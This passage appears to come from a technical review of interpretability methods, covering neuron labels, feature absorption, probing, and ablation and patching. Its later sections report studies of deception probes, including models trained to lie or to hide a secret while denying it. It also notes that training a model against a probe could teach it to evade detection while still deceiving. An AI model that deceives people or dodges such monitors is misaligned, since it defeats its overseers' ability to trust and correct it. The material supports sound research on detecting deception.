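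That caveat matters because he allows that a neuron can come to detect additional things. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". This history makes the mixture understandable, but an imaginative enough judge can connect almost any two concepts. It would help to know how often the same judge connects concepts paired at random.

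### Further evidence for neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do, without requiring an extra network.

Goodfire followed Cammarata's essay in November 2026 with a technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a "mixture of experts" model, in which each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero, the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. They also grouped each neuron's activity by which earlier components drove it and which later ones used its output. Most neurons had a single role, or one that far outweighed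 the rest, though the researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

A neuron's role can also be judged by its output. Whenever an MLP neuron is active, it adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for John, the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it pushes the model towards the word "John". Someone who looked only at these unrelated inputs would call the neuron polysemantic.

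### Replies to the neuron argument

According to the same news report, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Neurons could still be readable if that figure is right, because knowing what each part responds to is much less than knowing how millions of parts work together.

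In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a group posting as inneratom-ai (2026) tested the claim about sparsity on 23 models. The group allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model needed to keep for every token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Someone explaining a single prediction would have to deal with the number of neurons, whatever their share. In the model that Goodfire studied, the share rises from 7.8% to about 18% if one includes an additional always-on expert that Tigges and colleagues had left untouched.

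The group also noted that a neuron in a mixture-of-experts model may look selective because the router has already sorted the tokens its expert receives. In two such models, sorting the tokens with an ordinary clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. The group has not yet run that check on Goodfire's model or tested the 90% figure. Its results therefore count against the idea that few neurons matter at a time, but leave open whether each neuron has a single function.

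A more general objection concerns the text researchers use to examine neurons. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argued in November that the choice of dataset is "of paramount importance". The main reason to look inside a model is to anticipate what it will do in unfamiliar situations. If researchers look only at ordinary text, they may find tidy neurons because ordinary text is tidy. testingthewaters proposes testing the same explanations on random words, jailbreaks, system prompts, odd tokens that cause models to misbehave, and patterns the model has to learn from the prompt, and also suggests that an explanation should be more informative than just reading the prompt.

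The post reports no experiment of its own, but earlier work supports its concern. Shone and Dunlap cite 2021 work by Bolukbasi and colleagues as evidence that explanations of a neuron change with the dataset. A neuron that fires on one topic in news articles could also fire on something else in computer code, and a dataset without code would make it look simpler than it is.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggests a way to reconcile much of the evidence. She expects something like superposition in the residual stream, which needs more compression because it carries information between all the layers, but not among MLP neurons. She argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably use more resources than superposition saved. If she is right, Leask and colleagues, who studied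 the residual stream, and Tigges and colleagues, who studied MLP neurons, were looking at different problems. She supports this view with argument rather than measurement, but it fits the present results better than a claim that superposition is everywhere or nowhere.

### How a label is made and scored

Whatever the unit, somebody has to describe it. With millions of features or neurons to cover, researchers usually leave this to a language model. The procedure has four steps:

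1. Run the network on a large body of text and record how strongly the feature is active at each token.
2. Collect the passages that activate it most, sometimes with a few that activate it more weakly.
3. Give these to a language model and ask for a short description of what sets the feature off.
4. Give the description, without the activations, to a language model. Ask it to predict the feature's activity on further passages, and compare the predictions with the real values.

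The last step scores the label. In a simulation test, the language model predicts how strongly the feature is active at each token, and the score is often the correlation between the predicted and real values. In a detection test, the model predicts only whether the feature is active somewhere in a passage.

The weak point is the choice of passages. Suppose a feature fires on 200 of 10,000 passages, and the 20 that activate it most are all about coffee. The language model labels it "coffee". Counting the whole collection gives a less flattering result:

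| | About coffee | Not about coffee | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Feature does not fire | 450 | 9,350 | 9,800 |
| Total | 600 | 9,400 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of the feature's activity that fits the label, and recall is the share of the labelled concept that the feature catches:

*precision = 150 / 200 = 75%*

*recall = 150 / 600 = 25%*

The feature doesn't fire on 450 of the passages about coffee, three quarters of the total, and this wasn't visible in the top 20 examples. Reading more of the passages on which it fires would turn up the 50 that are about something else, but none of the 450 it misses. A researcher can find those only by collecting passages about coffee and checking whether the feature fires on them.

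Overall accuracy also hides the problem. Someone who used the label to predict when the feature fires would be right on 150 + 9,350 passages, or 95% of them, but someone who always predicted that it doesn't fire would be right on 98%.

### An early test of automated labels

OpenAI researchers used GPT-4 in 2023 to label about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Huang, Geiger and colleagues checked 300 of these labels, all from the best-scoring 0.6%, in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023). For each label, they had a language model write phrases that fit it and put them into sentences. They also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and checked whether that text fit the label.

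The neurons fired on 64% of the phrases that fit their labels (recall, as in the coffee example), and 50% of the text that activated them fit the labels (precision). Huang and colleagues swap the two terms because they treat the label as a prediction of what the neuron will do. A neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. The original scores had a correlation of −0.1 with the new results, so they didn't help predict which labels would hold up.

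Huang and colleagues explain how a bad label can get a high score. The original method scored each label on ten passages, five that strongly activated the neuron and five chosen at random. Imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the label "the years 2000 and 2001". The score can fall only if "2001" turns up in one of the random passages. If a proportion *p* of all passages contain it, the chance of that is

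*1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p*

With *p* at one in a thousand, the mistake would escape notice about 99.5% of the time.

They also tested whether the model uses the neurons in the way the labels suggest. On prompts such as "The year after 2023 is", they took a neuron whose label was about years and set its activation to the value it had on a prompt with a different year. If that neuron carried the year, the answer should have changed to match. They found no evidence that the labelled neurons worked this way. This result is less damaging to the labels than the failures on text, because a model could spread the year over many neurons that are each labelled correctly.

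These labels came from 2023 tools and described an old model, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's labels. But the flaw in the scoring applies to any method that tests a label mainly on the examples that suggested it.

### Feature absorption

Low recall can also come from the way autoencoders learn. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) studied features that seem to detect a word's first letter, where the right answer is easy to determine. In one autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, a feature fires on words that start with S, but not on "short". The model can still identify the first letter of "short", but that information has moved into a separate feature specific to the word.

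The sparsity penalty makes this arrangement attractive. Every time "short" occurs, a word starting with S occurs too. The natural description would use two features:

*"starts with S" + "short"*

But the autoencoder can include the S direction in its "short" feature and turn off the general S feature, reproducing the activations just as well with one active feature instead of two. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption and proved that it lowers the training loss whenever one feature occurs only alongside another.

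They also produced the effect deliberately, using artificial data generated from four known features and an autoencoder with room for exactly four. The autoencoder recovered all four features when they occurred independently. But when one feature occurred only alongside another, the autoencoder's version of the more general feature stopped firing wherever the specific one was present.

To confirm the account in Gemma, they trained a probe to find the direction for "starts with S". The "short" feature points only slightly along that direction, about a fifth as much as the main S feature, but it fires about five times as strongly, so its contribution is similar. Ablating the "short" feature sharply reduced the model's ability to name the first letter. After they removed the S component from the feature's direction, ablating the feature had little effect.

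They found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones. It was more common in larger and sparser autoencoders, so making an autoencoder bigger tends to make absorption worse. Their measure probably understates how common it is because it ignores cases where several features share the absorbed information.

Absorption affects both the premise that a feature is a real unit and the premise that its label is right. "Words starting with S, except 'short'" is probably not a unit the network uses, since the exception comes from the autoencoder's training. The label "starts with S" is also wrong in the cases where a more specific feature exists. This hardly matters for spelling, but it would be much more worrying if a feature labelled "deception" failed to activate on one familiar type of deception. The examples that activate it most strongly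 would make the label look just as convincing.

### Newer labels and harder tests

The best current labels come from AI agents that run experiments on a neuron before they describe it. In one of several tests of such labels by Tigges and colleagues, a language model given only the label could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. But random text is an easy comparison. The label "coffee" would pass even if the feature responded to all hot drinks, and exposing the error would require passages about tea.

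Their simulation test is harder to pass with a vague label, because it measures whether the label captures what the rest of the network uses from the neuron. They ablated a neuron, which damages the model's predictions, and then replaced its strong activations with values that a language model had predicted from the label. This repaired 73% of the damage that they judged repairable. The agents could also use a label to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This suggests that the label is precise for the strongest activations, but it does not show how many weaker or unusual cases the label misses.

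Labels can also go wrong if they describe only what activates a neuron. The automated description of the "John" neuron that Shone and Dunlap examined does not mention John. Similarly, Cammarata describes a *Titanic* neuron that seemed to have unrelated functions. It was often detecting that the next word was "boat", which his labelling tool missed because it used only the preceding text.

Imperfect labels may still be good enough to search with. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons partly by their automated descriptions and used those neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search, though usually worse than classifiers trained for the task.

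### What it takes to call a head a name mover

The same standards apply to labels for attention heads. Ablation can show that a head in GPT-2 small matters on IOI prompts, but not that it is a name mover. It could matter because it copies the right name, because it suppresses the wrong one, or because other heads depend on its usual output.

Before calling the attention head a name mover, researchers should define the term. A reasonable definition is a head that attends to names and raises the logit of whichever name it attends to. The head's attention on IOI prompts supports the first part of that definition, and the copying test that Wang and colleagues ran on its weights supports the second.

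Neither result shows that the head only moves names. If it copies places and dates just as readily, "name mover" has low precision and "copying head" would be a better label. If it ignores names in most other kinds of sentence, the label has low recall. Checking for these problems would require running the head on ordinary text, including passages without names. A larger drop in the logit difference on IOI prompts would not be a substitute.

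## What a probe's accuracy shows

A linear probe, the simplest kind, reads a chosen property, such as whether a statement is true, along a single direction in the activations. For a yes-or-no property it computes

*p = σ(w · h + b)*

Here *h* is the vector of activations at one layer and token position, *w* is a direction, *b* is a constant, and *σ* converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts *w* and *b* on labelled examples until *p* is close to 1 where the property is present and close to 0 where it is absent. If the property has many possible values, the probe computes a separate score for each.

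Suppose a model is filling the gap in "the boy with the keys ___ the door", and a probe on its activations can tell with 99% accuracy whether the subject of such sentences is singular or plural. Researchers might cite that figure for any of four claims:

1. The activations contain enough information to decode the subject's number.
2. The model computes the subject's number, rather than passing along something the input already states.
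3. The model uses this information to choose between "lock" and "locks".
4. The activations represent the subject's number, in a sense that allows them to be wrong about it.

A probe's accuracy directly supports only the claim that a property can be decoded from the model's activations, and some of that accuracy may come from the probe learning the task itself.

### Control tasks

A flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn almost any task from activations that preserve the input. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure this. Hewitt and Liang trained probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model, to predict which of 45 parts of speech each word had. For a control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred, and trained the same kind of probe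 on those labels. The random labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its label.

Selectivity is the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the random ones. For a probe with one hidden layer, it was

*97.3 − 92.8 = 4.5 points*

A linear probe and a more flexible probe had almost the same accuracy on the real labels, 97.2% and 97.3%. On random labels, the linear probe's accuracy was only 71.2%, which gives it a selectivity of 26 points. The more flexible probe can memorise arbitrary labels nearly as well as it predicts real ones, so its 97.3% is weak evidence that ELMo's activations encode grammar. Accuracy on the real labels alone does not reveal this difference between the probes.

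Low selectivity shows only that the probe could have memorised the real labels, not that it did. Measuring selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes may be more accurate on the first layer because it makes the word easier to identify.

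This points to a weakness in the method, because control accuracy then depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) makes a similar objection. Its probing method scored 74.5% on random part-of-speech labels, 19.8 points below its score on the real ones. That would make it the least selective method in the comparison, but other tests in the paper pointed to the opposite conclusion.

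Randomizing the labels also has to preserve any shortcut that a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would help it solve a task when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels only among activations at the same position. They compared probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the main layers they studied, all 50 probes beat their shuffled controls, by an average of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

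A probe can pass a control task even if the model did not compute the property. One way to test whether it did is to run the same probe on an untrained network, which can preserve its input but has learned nothing.

### Changing what the probe reads

Researchers can test whether the model uses a property by removing it from the activations, or switching it to another value, and seeing whether the output changes. This method, called causal probing, can mislead if some of the information survives the removal or if the intervention also damages other information.

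Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured both problems in BERT, a language model from 2018, using sentences like the one about the boy and the keys. They tried to change the subject's number without affecting the number of the other noun ("keys"). They trained separate validation probes on other data to read both numbers after each intervention. Completeness is how closely the validation probe's reading of the subject matches the intended result. Selectivity, which here has a different meaning from Hewitt and Liang's, is how little its reading of the other noun changes. Both run from 0 to 1, and reliability combines them:

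*R = 2CS / (C + S)*

In the final layer, with each method at its most reliable setting, the scores were:

| Method | Intervention | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Removes the number, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removes the number, linear | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| FGSM | Switches the number, nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AlterRep | Switches the number, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |

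If BERT's output stays the same after INLP, this is poor evidence that BERT ignores the subject's number, since most of the information may remain. FGSM may change the output by damaging information about the other noun. AlterRep gives the clearest result. At most settings, it eliminated nearly all of BERT's 98.6% accuracy at choosing the verb, which is good evidence that BERT uses the subject's number. However, this result comes from the final layer, where use is easiest to detect because that layer feeds directly into the prediction. In layers 1 to 9, the nonlinear methods were more reliable.

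The low completeness of the removal methods may be partly an artefact. The noun "boy" is always either singular or plural in an English sentence, so the validation probes were never trained on activations without information about number. Canby and colleagues think this makes removal a poor basis for causal probing in general, and recommend switching a property's value instead.

A direction that detects a property well may still be poor at controlling behaviour. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) trained probes for deception and also steered models, and found that accurate detection did not guarantee effective control.

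### Probes for truth

Probing for truth is more ambitious than probing for grammatical number. If a probe could show whether a model takes a statement to be true, people could detect lies by comparing the probe's result with what the model asserts.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt a truth probe by Azaria and Mitchell for Meta's LLaMA 30B. They trained it on labelled statements about topics such as animals and cities and tested it on other topics. On scientific facts it was 81–83% accurate, depending on the layer. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 37–41%. After they added the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data, it rose only to 53–60%. Random guessing would be right about half the time, so the scores below 50% suggest that the probe was responding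 to the familiar fact in each statement and not to the negation.

Burns and colleagues had proposed a method in 2022 that needs no labels. It takes pairs consisting of a statement and its negation. If *p⁺* and *p⁻* are the probe's outputs for the two, training minimises the average of

*(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²*

The left-hand term is small when the two outputs add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The other term stops the probe from outputting 0.5 for every statement. Levinstein and Herrmann report that the original probes were often more than 80% accurate, and slightly more accurate than the models' own answers, but only 62.1% accurate on GPT-J, the only model tested with the same basic design as today's chatbots.

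On LLaMA 30B, the method achieved a low loss but was only 50–57% accurate. In the last layer, the average output was 0.97 for plain statements and 0.035 for negated ones, so the probe had learned to detect negation. Outputs of 0.97 for every plain statement and 0.03 for every negated one give a loss of 0.0009 per pair, even if half the plain statements are false. Burns and colleagues had included a normalisation step to prevent this, but it didn't work on these sentences, which were shorter than most of the original examples.

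Levinstein and Herrmann accept that a better normalisation might fix that failure. Their more basic objection is that many properties besides truth satisfy the same equation. For example, the probability that a statement is both true and commonly believed, added to the probability that it isn't, also equals 1. Labels don't solve this problem, because researchers can confidently label only uncontroversial statements, which also tend to be commonly believed and easy to verify online. A truth probe would be most useful on disputed questions, where true statements may not be commonly believed or easy to verify, and where nobody has reliable labels.

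### When an internal state counts as a belief

Levinstein and Herrmann cite three conditions that the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed for a pattern of activations to represent a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use that information, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property.

To illustrate the requirement that a model use what a probe finds, they describe an uncle whose stock tips are always wrong. Someone who reverses his tips can forecast prices accurately, but the uncle doesn't believe those forecasts and buys shares according to his own predictions. A probe can similarly turn a model's activations into accurate answers that play no part in the model's own processing.

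Accuracy counts every wrong output as the probe's mistake, even when the model has misrepresented the sentence and the probe has read the activations correctly. Suppose a probe outputs "plural" for a sentence about one boy. If the model then writes the plural verb "lock", the activations probably carried the wrong number and the model used it. If it writes "locks", the mistake is more likely the probe's.

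Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set out four requirements for a state to be belief-like, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: the decoded beliefs are mostly true on questions where the model should know the answer.
- Coherence: they are roughly consistent with one another, including when someone negates, combines or rephrases statements.
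- Uniformity: the same way of decoding works across subjects, from cities to arithmetic.
- Use: the state helps determine what the model does.

The probe that failed on negated facts was accurate on its original data but not coherent. The unlabelled method optimized for one form of coherence without achieving accuracy. Neither test checked whether the model uses the information the probe detects.

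Some critics argue that a language model can't have beliefs because it only predicts the next token. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that a system's goal doesn't determine how the system achieves it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, and humans came to track the truth in some domains because doing so helped them reproduce. Whether language models do something similar is an empirical question, and it's reasonable to leave it open. But anyone who claims that a model is lying assumes that it has beliefs, because lying is usually defined as asserting something one believes to be false.

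### Deception probes under test

In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, trained linear probes on the activations of models instructed to be honest or dishonest. They reported that a probe could catch at least 96% of deceptive replies while raising false alarms on 1% of ordinary ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found that the released code set the alarm threshold differently from the method described. After they corrected this, the share of deceptive replies caught in the role-play dataset fell to 73.2%.

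Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute then tested detectors on two kinds of lie. In the first test, they used prompts to push models into giving wrong answers to trivia questions the models could otherwise answer. In the second, they trained 13 models to conceal something, for example to tailor replies to a user's supposed gender while denying any knowledge of it. They kept only replies in which the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief. They scored the detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed. Guessing scores 0.5 on this measure.

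On the same underlying models, the Apollo probe's median score fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on trained ones. A new probe, which reads the model's activations as the model answers the question "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. The Apollo probe's AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so it still ranked lies above honest replies fairly often, but its threshold no longer separated them well. When the researchers put the gender secret in a prompt instead, the Apollo probe still scored only 0.5, whereas the "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85. Training therefore seems to explain the new probe's drop, but the Apollo probe apparently can't detect this type of lie even when it is prompted.

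Earlier tests of trained liars are harder to interpret. A model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise, and Cooney and colleagues found limited evidence of such beliefs in seven existing families of models. They also found doubtful labels in part of Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection on which several detectors had scored near chance. Their checker, a language model, disagreed with the supposedly correct answer in 34% of the samples marked as lies.

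Lies that a model tells without being instructed to may be the hardest to detect. The detector in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) separated instructed deception from truthful replies almost perfectly. But at its working threshold, it flagged only 9% of spontaneous lies by an 8-billion-parameter model and 2% of those by a 70-billion-parameter model. The researchers don't regard this as strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the lies it missed were subtle.

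### What the probes were tracking

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for the reasons behind such failures. They had three models answer factual questions both as a normal assistant and in the role of someone with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. After checking, they had 8,916 responses. Most of the eight earlier probes separated the true answers from the false ones well, but they could have done this from the prompts alone, since every false answer followed an instruction to play a role. The researchers therefore placed both answers after the same role-play prompt and scored them again.

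They also built a set of questions in which the right answer breaks a formatting instruction. Asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the model gives either "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong brackets, or "[11]", which is wrong but obedient. The table gives AUROC for some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B:

| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same role-play prompt | Right answer disobeys |
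|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest (Apollo) | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Answers to "did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| The researchers' new data | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The Apollo probe's drop to below chance suggests that it had been relying on the prompt. The results are worse in the last column, where seven of the eight earlier probes scored below 0.4, meaning they usually rated an obedient wrong answer as more truthful than a disobedient right one. The eighth scored 0.96, but only because its ranking was generally reversed, and it did badly elsewhere.

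The new probe's training data included questions where the prompt required the wrong answer, labelled by whether each answer was factually correct, so its perfect score on the bracket test is unsurprising. Its success on the role-play answers is more impressive, because it wasn't trained on those roles. But some confounders remain unidentified. On Google's Gemma 4 31B, the "did you lie?" probe did almost perfectly on the bracket test and two similar ones, but scored only 0.17 when both answers followed the same role-play prompt.

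These results also depend on what counts as a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues compare every answer with the answer the model gives as a normal assistant. If a model playing a flat-earther temporarily adopts the character's beliefs, then a probe that follows the character is arguably working correctly.

### How the labels limit what a probe can mean

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows the problem in its simplest form. A model learns a secret value, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally but give a rival the opposite value. If the secret is 1, the two possible labels are:

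| | Ally asks | Rival asks |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 1 | 1 |
| Answer the game calls for | 1 | 0 |

With allies, the labels are always identical. A researcher who trains a probe only on those conversations may call it a truth probe, but it would be exactly the same probe if the researcher had meant it to predict the required answer. With rivals, the labels are always opposite, so

*AUROC for the required answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth*

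Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. A probe trained on the model's conversations with allies scored 0.006 for truth on its conversations with rivals, but a probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. The information was still there, so the first probe's low score doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth.

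The second probe had about twice as many examples, so separating the labels may not explain the whole improvement. The prompt also stated the secret value, so the probe may have been reading a copy of it rather than anything like a belief. The labels don't determine whether a probe will track the truth or the model's answer. In two models that gave rivals the same answer regardless of the secret, probes trained only on allies still tracked the truth, with scores of 0.82 and 0.97.

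The same ambiguity affects ordinary lie detection. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise gets right. This definition is reasonable for instructed lies, but if all the honest examples come from prompts without such an instruction, the label "lie" matches "the prompt asks for deception" in every example. A probe could then reach perfect accuracy by detecting the instruction, without using any information about the reply. More of the same data wouldn't help. The researcher needs truthful replies given under an instruction to deceive, and lies told without one.

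Some results suggest probes find something more general. *Rift* (2026) reports that a deception probe built on Alibaba's Qwen worked on two other model families, and that the signal carried over to other languages and other ways of eliciting lies. This makes it less likely that the probe depends on particular words. But the probe could still be detecting a general representation of having been told to deceive, unless some of the lies were spontaneous. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trained separate probes for different types of deception, and found that the matching probe was among the three best for its type in only 8 of 16 cases. The researchers think the probes may partly share a signal of deceptive intent.

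Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some models can reliably deceive people with statements that are misleading but not false. A probe trained on labels based on falsehood would miss this deception even if it detected every false statement.

### When good predictions are enough

One could reply that a monitor is useful if its alarms reliably coincide with bad behaviour, whether or not it detects beliefs. Cooney and colleagues call this the weak hope for lie detectors, which would be one auditing tool among several. The strong hope is that lie detectors could support claims such as "this model does not believe it has a certain goal" with at least 95% confidence. Cooney and colleagues consider the weak hope plausible and the strong one far out of reach.

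The reply is sound if whatever the probe tracks still accompanies deception where people use it, and if someone has measured the probe's errors there. Suppose a company wants to know whether customers are instructing its chatbot to deceive others. A probe that detects the instruction would work for that, perhaps better than one that detects the lie. The same probe would be nearly useless against a model that had learned during training to deceive without being told. Training a model against a probe could also teach the model to avoid the signal while still deceiving.

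Even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms when lies are rare. If 100 of 100,000 replies are lies, a probe that catches 73.2% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will raise about 73 correct alarms and 999 false ones. That may be acceptable if people or other tools can check the flagged transcripts. There is no similar way to check the replies the probe doesn't flag, and a developer who treats the lack of a flag as evidence of honesty is relying on the strong hope.

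## What ablation and patching show about causes

Unlike probes, ablation and patching change a network's activations, so they can provide evidence about causes. That evidence depends on the fourth premise, that the intervention isolates a cause. This is hard to guarantee because one component's output feeds into many others, which may then behave in ways they never would on ordinary text.

### What a patching score measures

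Researchers usually express a patching result as the share of a behaviour that it restores. They need three logit differences: one from a clean prompt, one from a corrupted prompt that makes the model prefer another answer, and one from the corrupted prompt after they have copied in an activation from the clean run. Mechanistic Validity's *A01 — Structural Causal Models (Pearl Causal Hierarchy)* gives the usual formula:

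*score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)*

If the clean logit difference is 3, the corrupted one −1 and the patched one 2, then

*score = (2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 3/4 = 75%*

Copying the activation closed 75% of the gap between the two prompts. This score isn't the component's share of the total effect, because a second component further along the same route could also score 75%, and the scores need not add up to 100%.

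The score also depends on the corrupted prompt. If a milder corruption lowered the logit difference only to 2, a patched value of 2.75 would also score 75%, though the patch would have moved the difference by 0.75 instead of 3. Lan and colleagues add that corruption can push activations outside their normal range.

The direction of patching also matters. Suppose the model gets the answer right if either of two heads supplies a signal. Copying one head's clean activation into the corrupted run restores the answer, but copying its corrupted activation into the clean run does nothing, because the other head still works. If the model needs both heads, the first patch does nothing and the second breaks the answer. Someone who patches in only one direction will miss one of these arrangements.

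### Necessity, sufficiency, completeness and minimality

Researchers use interventions to test four properties of a circuit:

- Necessity: the behaviour fails, or gets much worse, without the circuit.
- Causal sufficiency: the circuit is enough to produce the behaviour without the rest of the network. Faithfulness scores are meant to measure this.
- Completeness: the circuit leaves out nothing that the model uses for the behaviour, including backups.
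- Minimality: the circuit contains nothing superfluous.

In statistics, "causal sufficiency" instead means that the variables under study have no unmeasured common causes. A circuit can be sufficient in the earlier sense whether or not an analysis meets this condition.

Backup heads show why researchers have to test these properties separately. Suppose that removing either of two heads alone lowers the logit difference by 5%, but removing both lowers it by 60%. If the effects were additive, removing both would lower it by only 10%. The other 50 points arise because each head compensates when the other is missing. Testing one head at a time would suggest that neither is necessary, although the model relies heavily on having at least one of them.

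Wang and colleagues allowed for this in their definition of minimality for the IOI circuit. Under that definition, a head belongs in the circuit if removing it makes a large difference after some other set of heads has been removed. In the example, removing the second head lowers performance by 5 points while the first is present and by 55 points once the first is absent, so both heads qualify.

This kind of compensation also occurs outside IOI. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated one attention layer of a language model and found that another layer partly compensated. They also found late MLP layers that suppress whichever token the model currently ranks highest. If such a layer suppresses less when the token has less support, it will hide part of an ablation's effect without being a backup in the ordinary sense.

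*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) turned informal criteria for circuits into statistical tests of whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is localised in the circuit, and whether the circuit is minimal. The Docstring circuit, which helps a small model complete the documentation of Python functions, passed the minimality test. But for two of the circuits, removing 20% of the connections had little effect on how well they approximated the model. A researcher who describes every connection in such a circuit as part of the mechanism is probably including some that do very little.

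### What to put in a component's place

Each of these tests requires the researcher to replace something, and there are three common choices:

| Ablation | Replacement | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | The component may never normally output anything close to zero |
| Mean | Its average over many inputs | The average removes all variation and may itself be an unusual value |
| Resampling | Its value on another input | The other input may bring in misleading information |

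Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) argues for resampling. Researchers who say that a component doesn't matter usually mean that it carries no information relevant to the task, not that the network would work equally well without it. Resampling keeps the component's usual range of values but breaks the link between those values and the current input.

If a component outputs +10 on half of all inputs and −10 on the other half, mean ablation replaces its output with 0, a value that later layers have never received from it. If performance then drops, the component might have carried useful information, or the unfamiliar value might just have disrupted the later layers. Resampling avoids the second possibility because it supplies +10 or −10.

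However, if the component does carry relevant information, resampling replaces it with information about some other input. On an IOI prompt, that could push the model towards the wrong name, whereas a neutral value would have favoured neither name. None of the three methods measures only the effect of removing the information.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders found in 2024 that faithfulness scores are highly sensitive to seemingly minor details of the ablation, and concluded that the scores partly reflect the researchers' choices. This applies to the 87% score for IOI, which was measured using mean ablation.

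### How a worse circuit can get a better score

Faithfulness scores might still be useful for choosing between circuits, even if their absolute values depend on the method. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this. They were concerned that replacing everything outside a circuit changes the inputs to the remaining components, so a circuit might score well because it performs well under the replacements, rather than because it reflects how the network normally works. They call this context distortion.

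They used four tasks with published circuits in pretrained models, including IOI, and ten in small models built to have known mechanisms. Starting from each known circuit, they swapped some of its components for others outside it, so that all the candidates were the same size. They scored each candidate's faithfulness on 100 prompts using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the circuit's probabilities *q* are from the intact model's probabilities *p*:

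*D(p, q) = Σ p log(p / q)*

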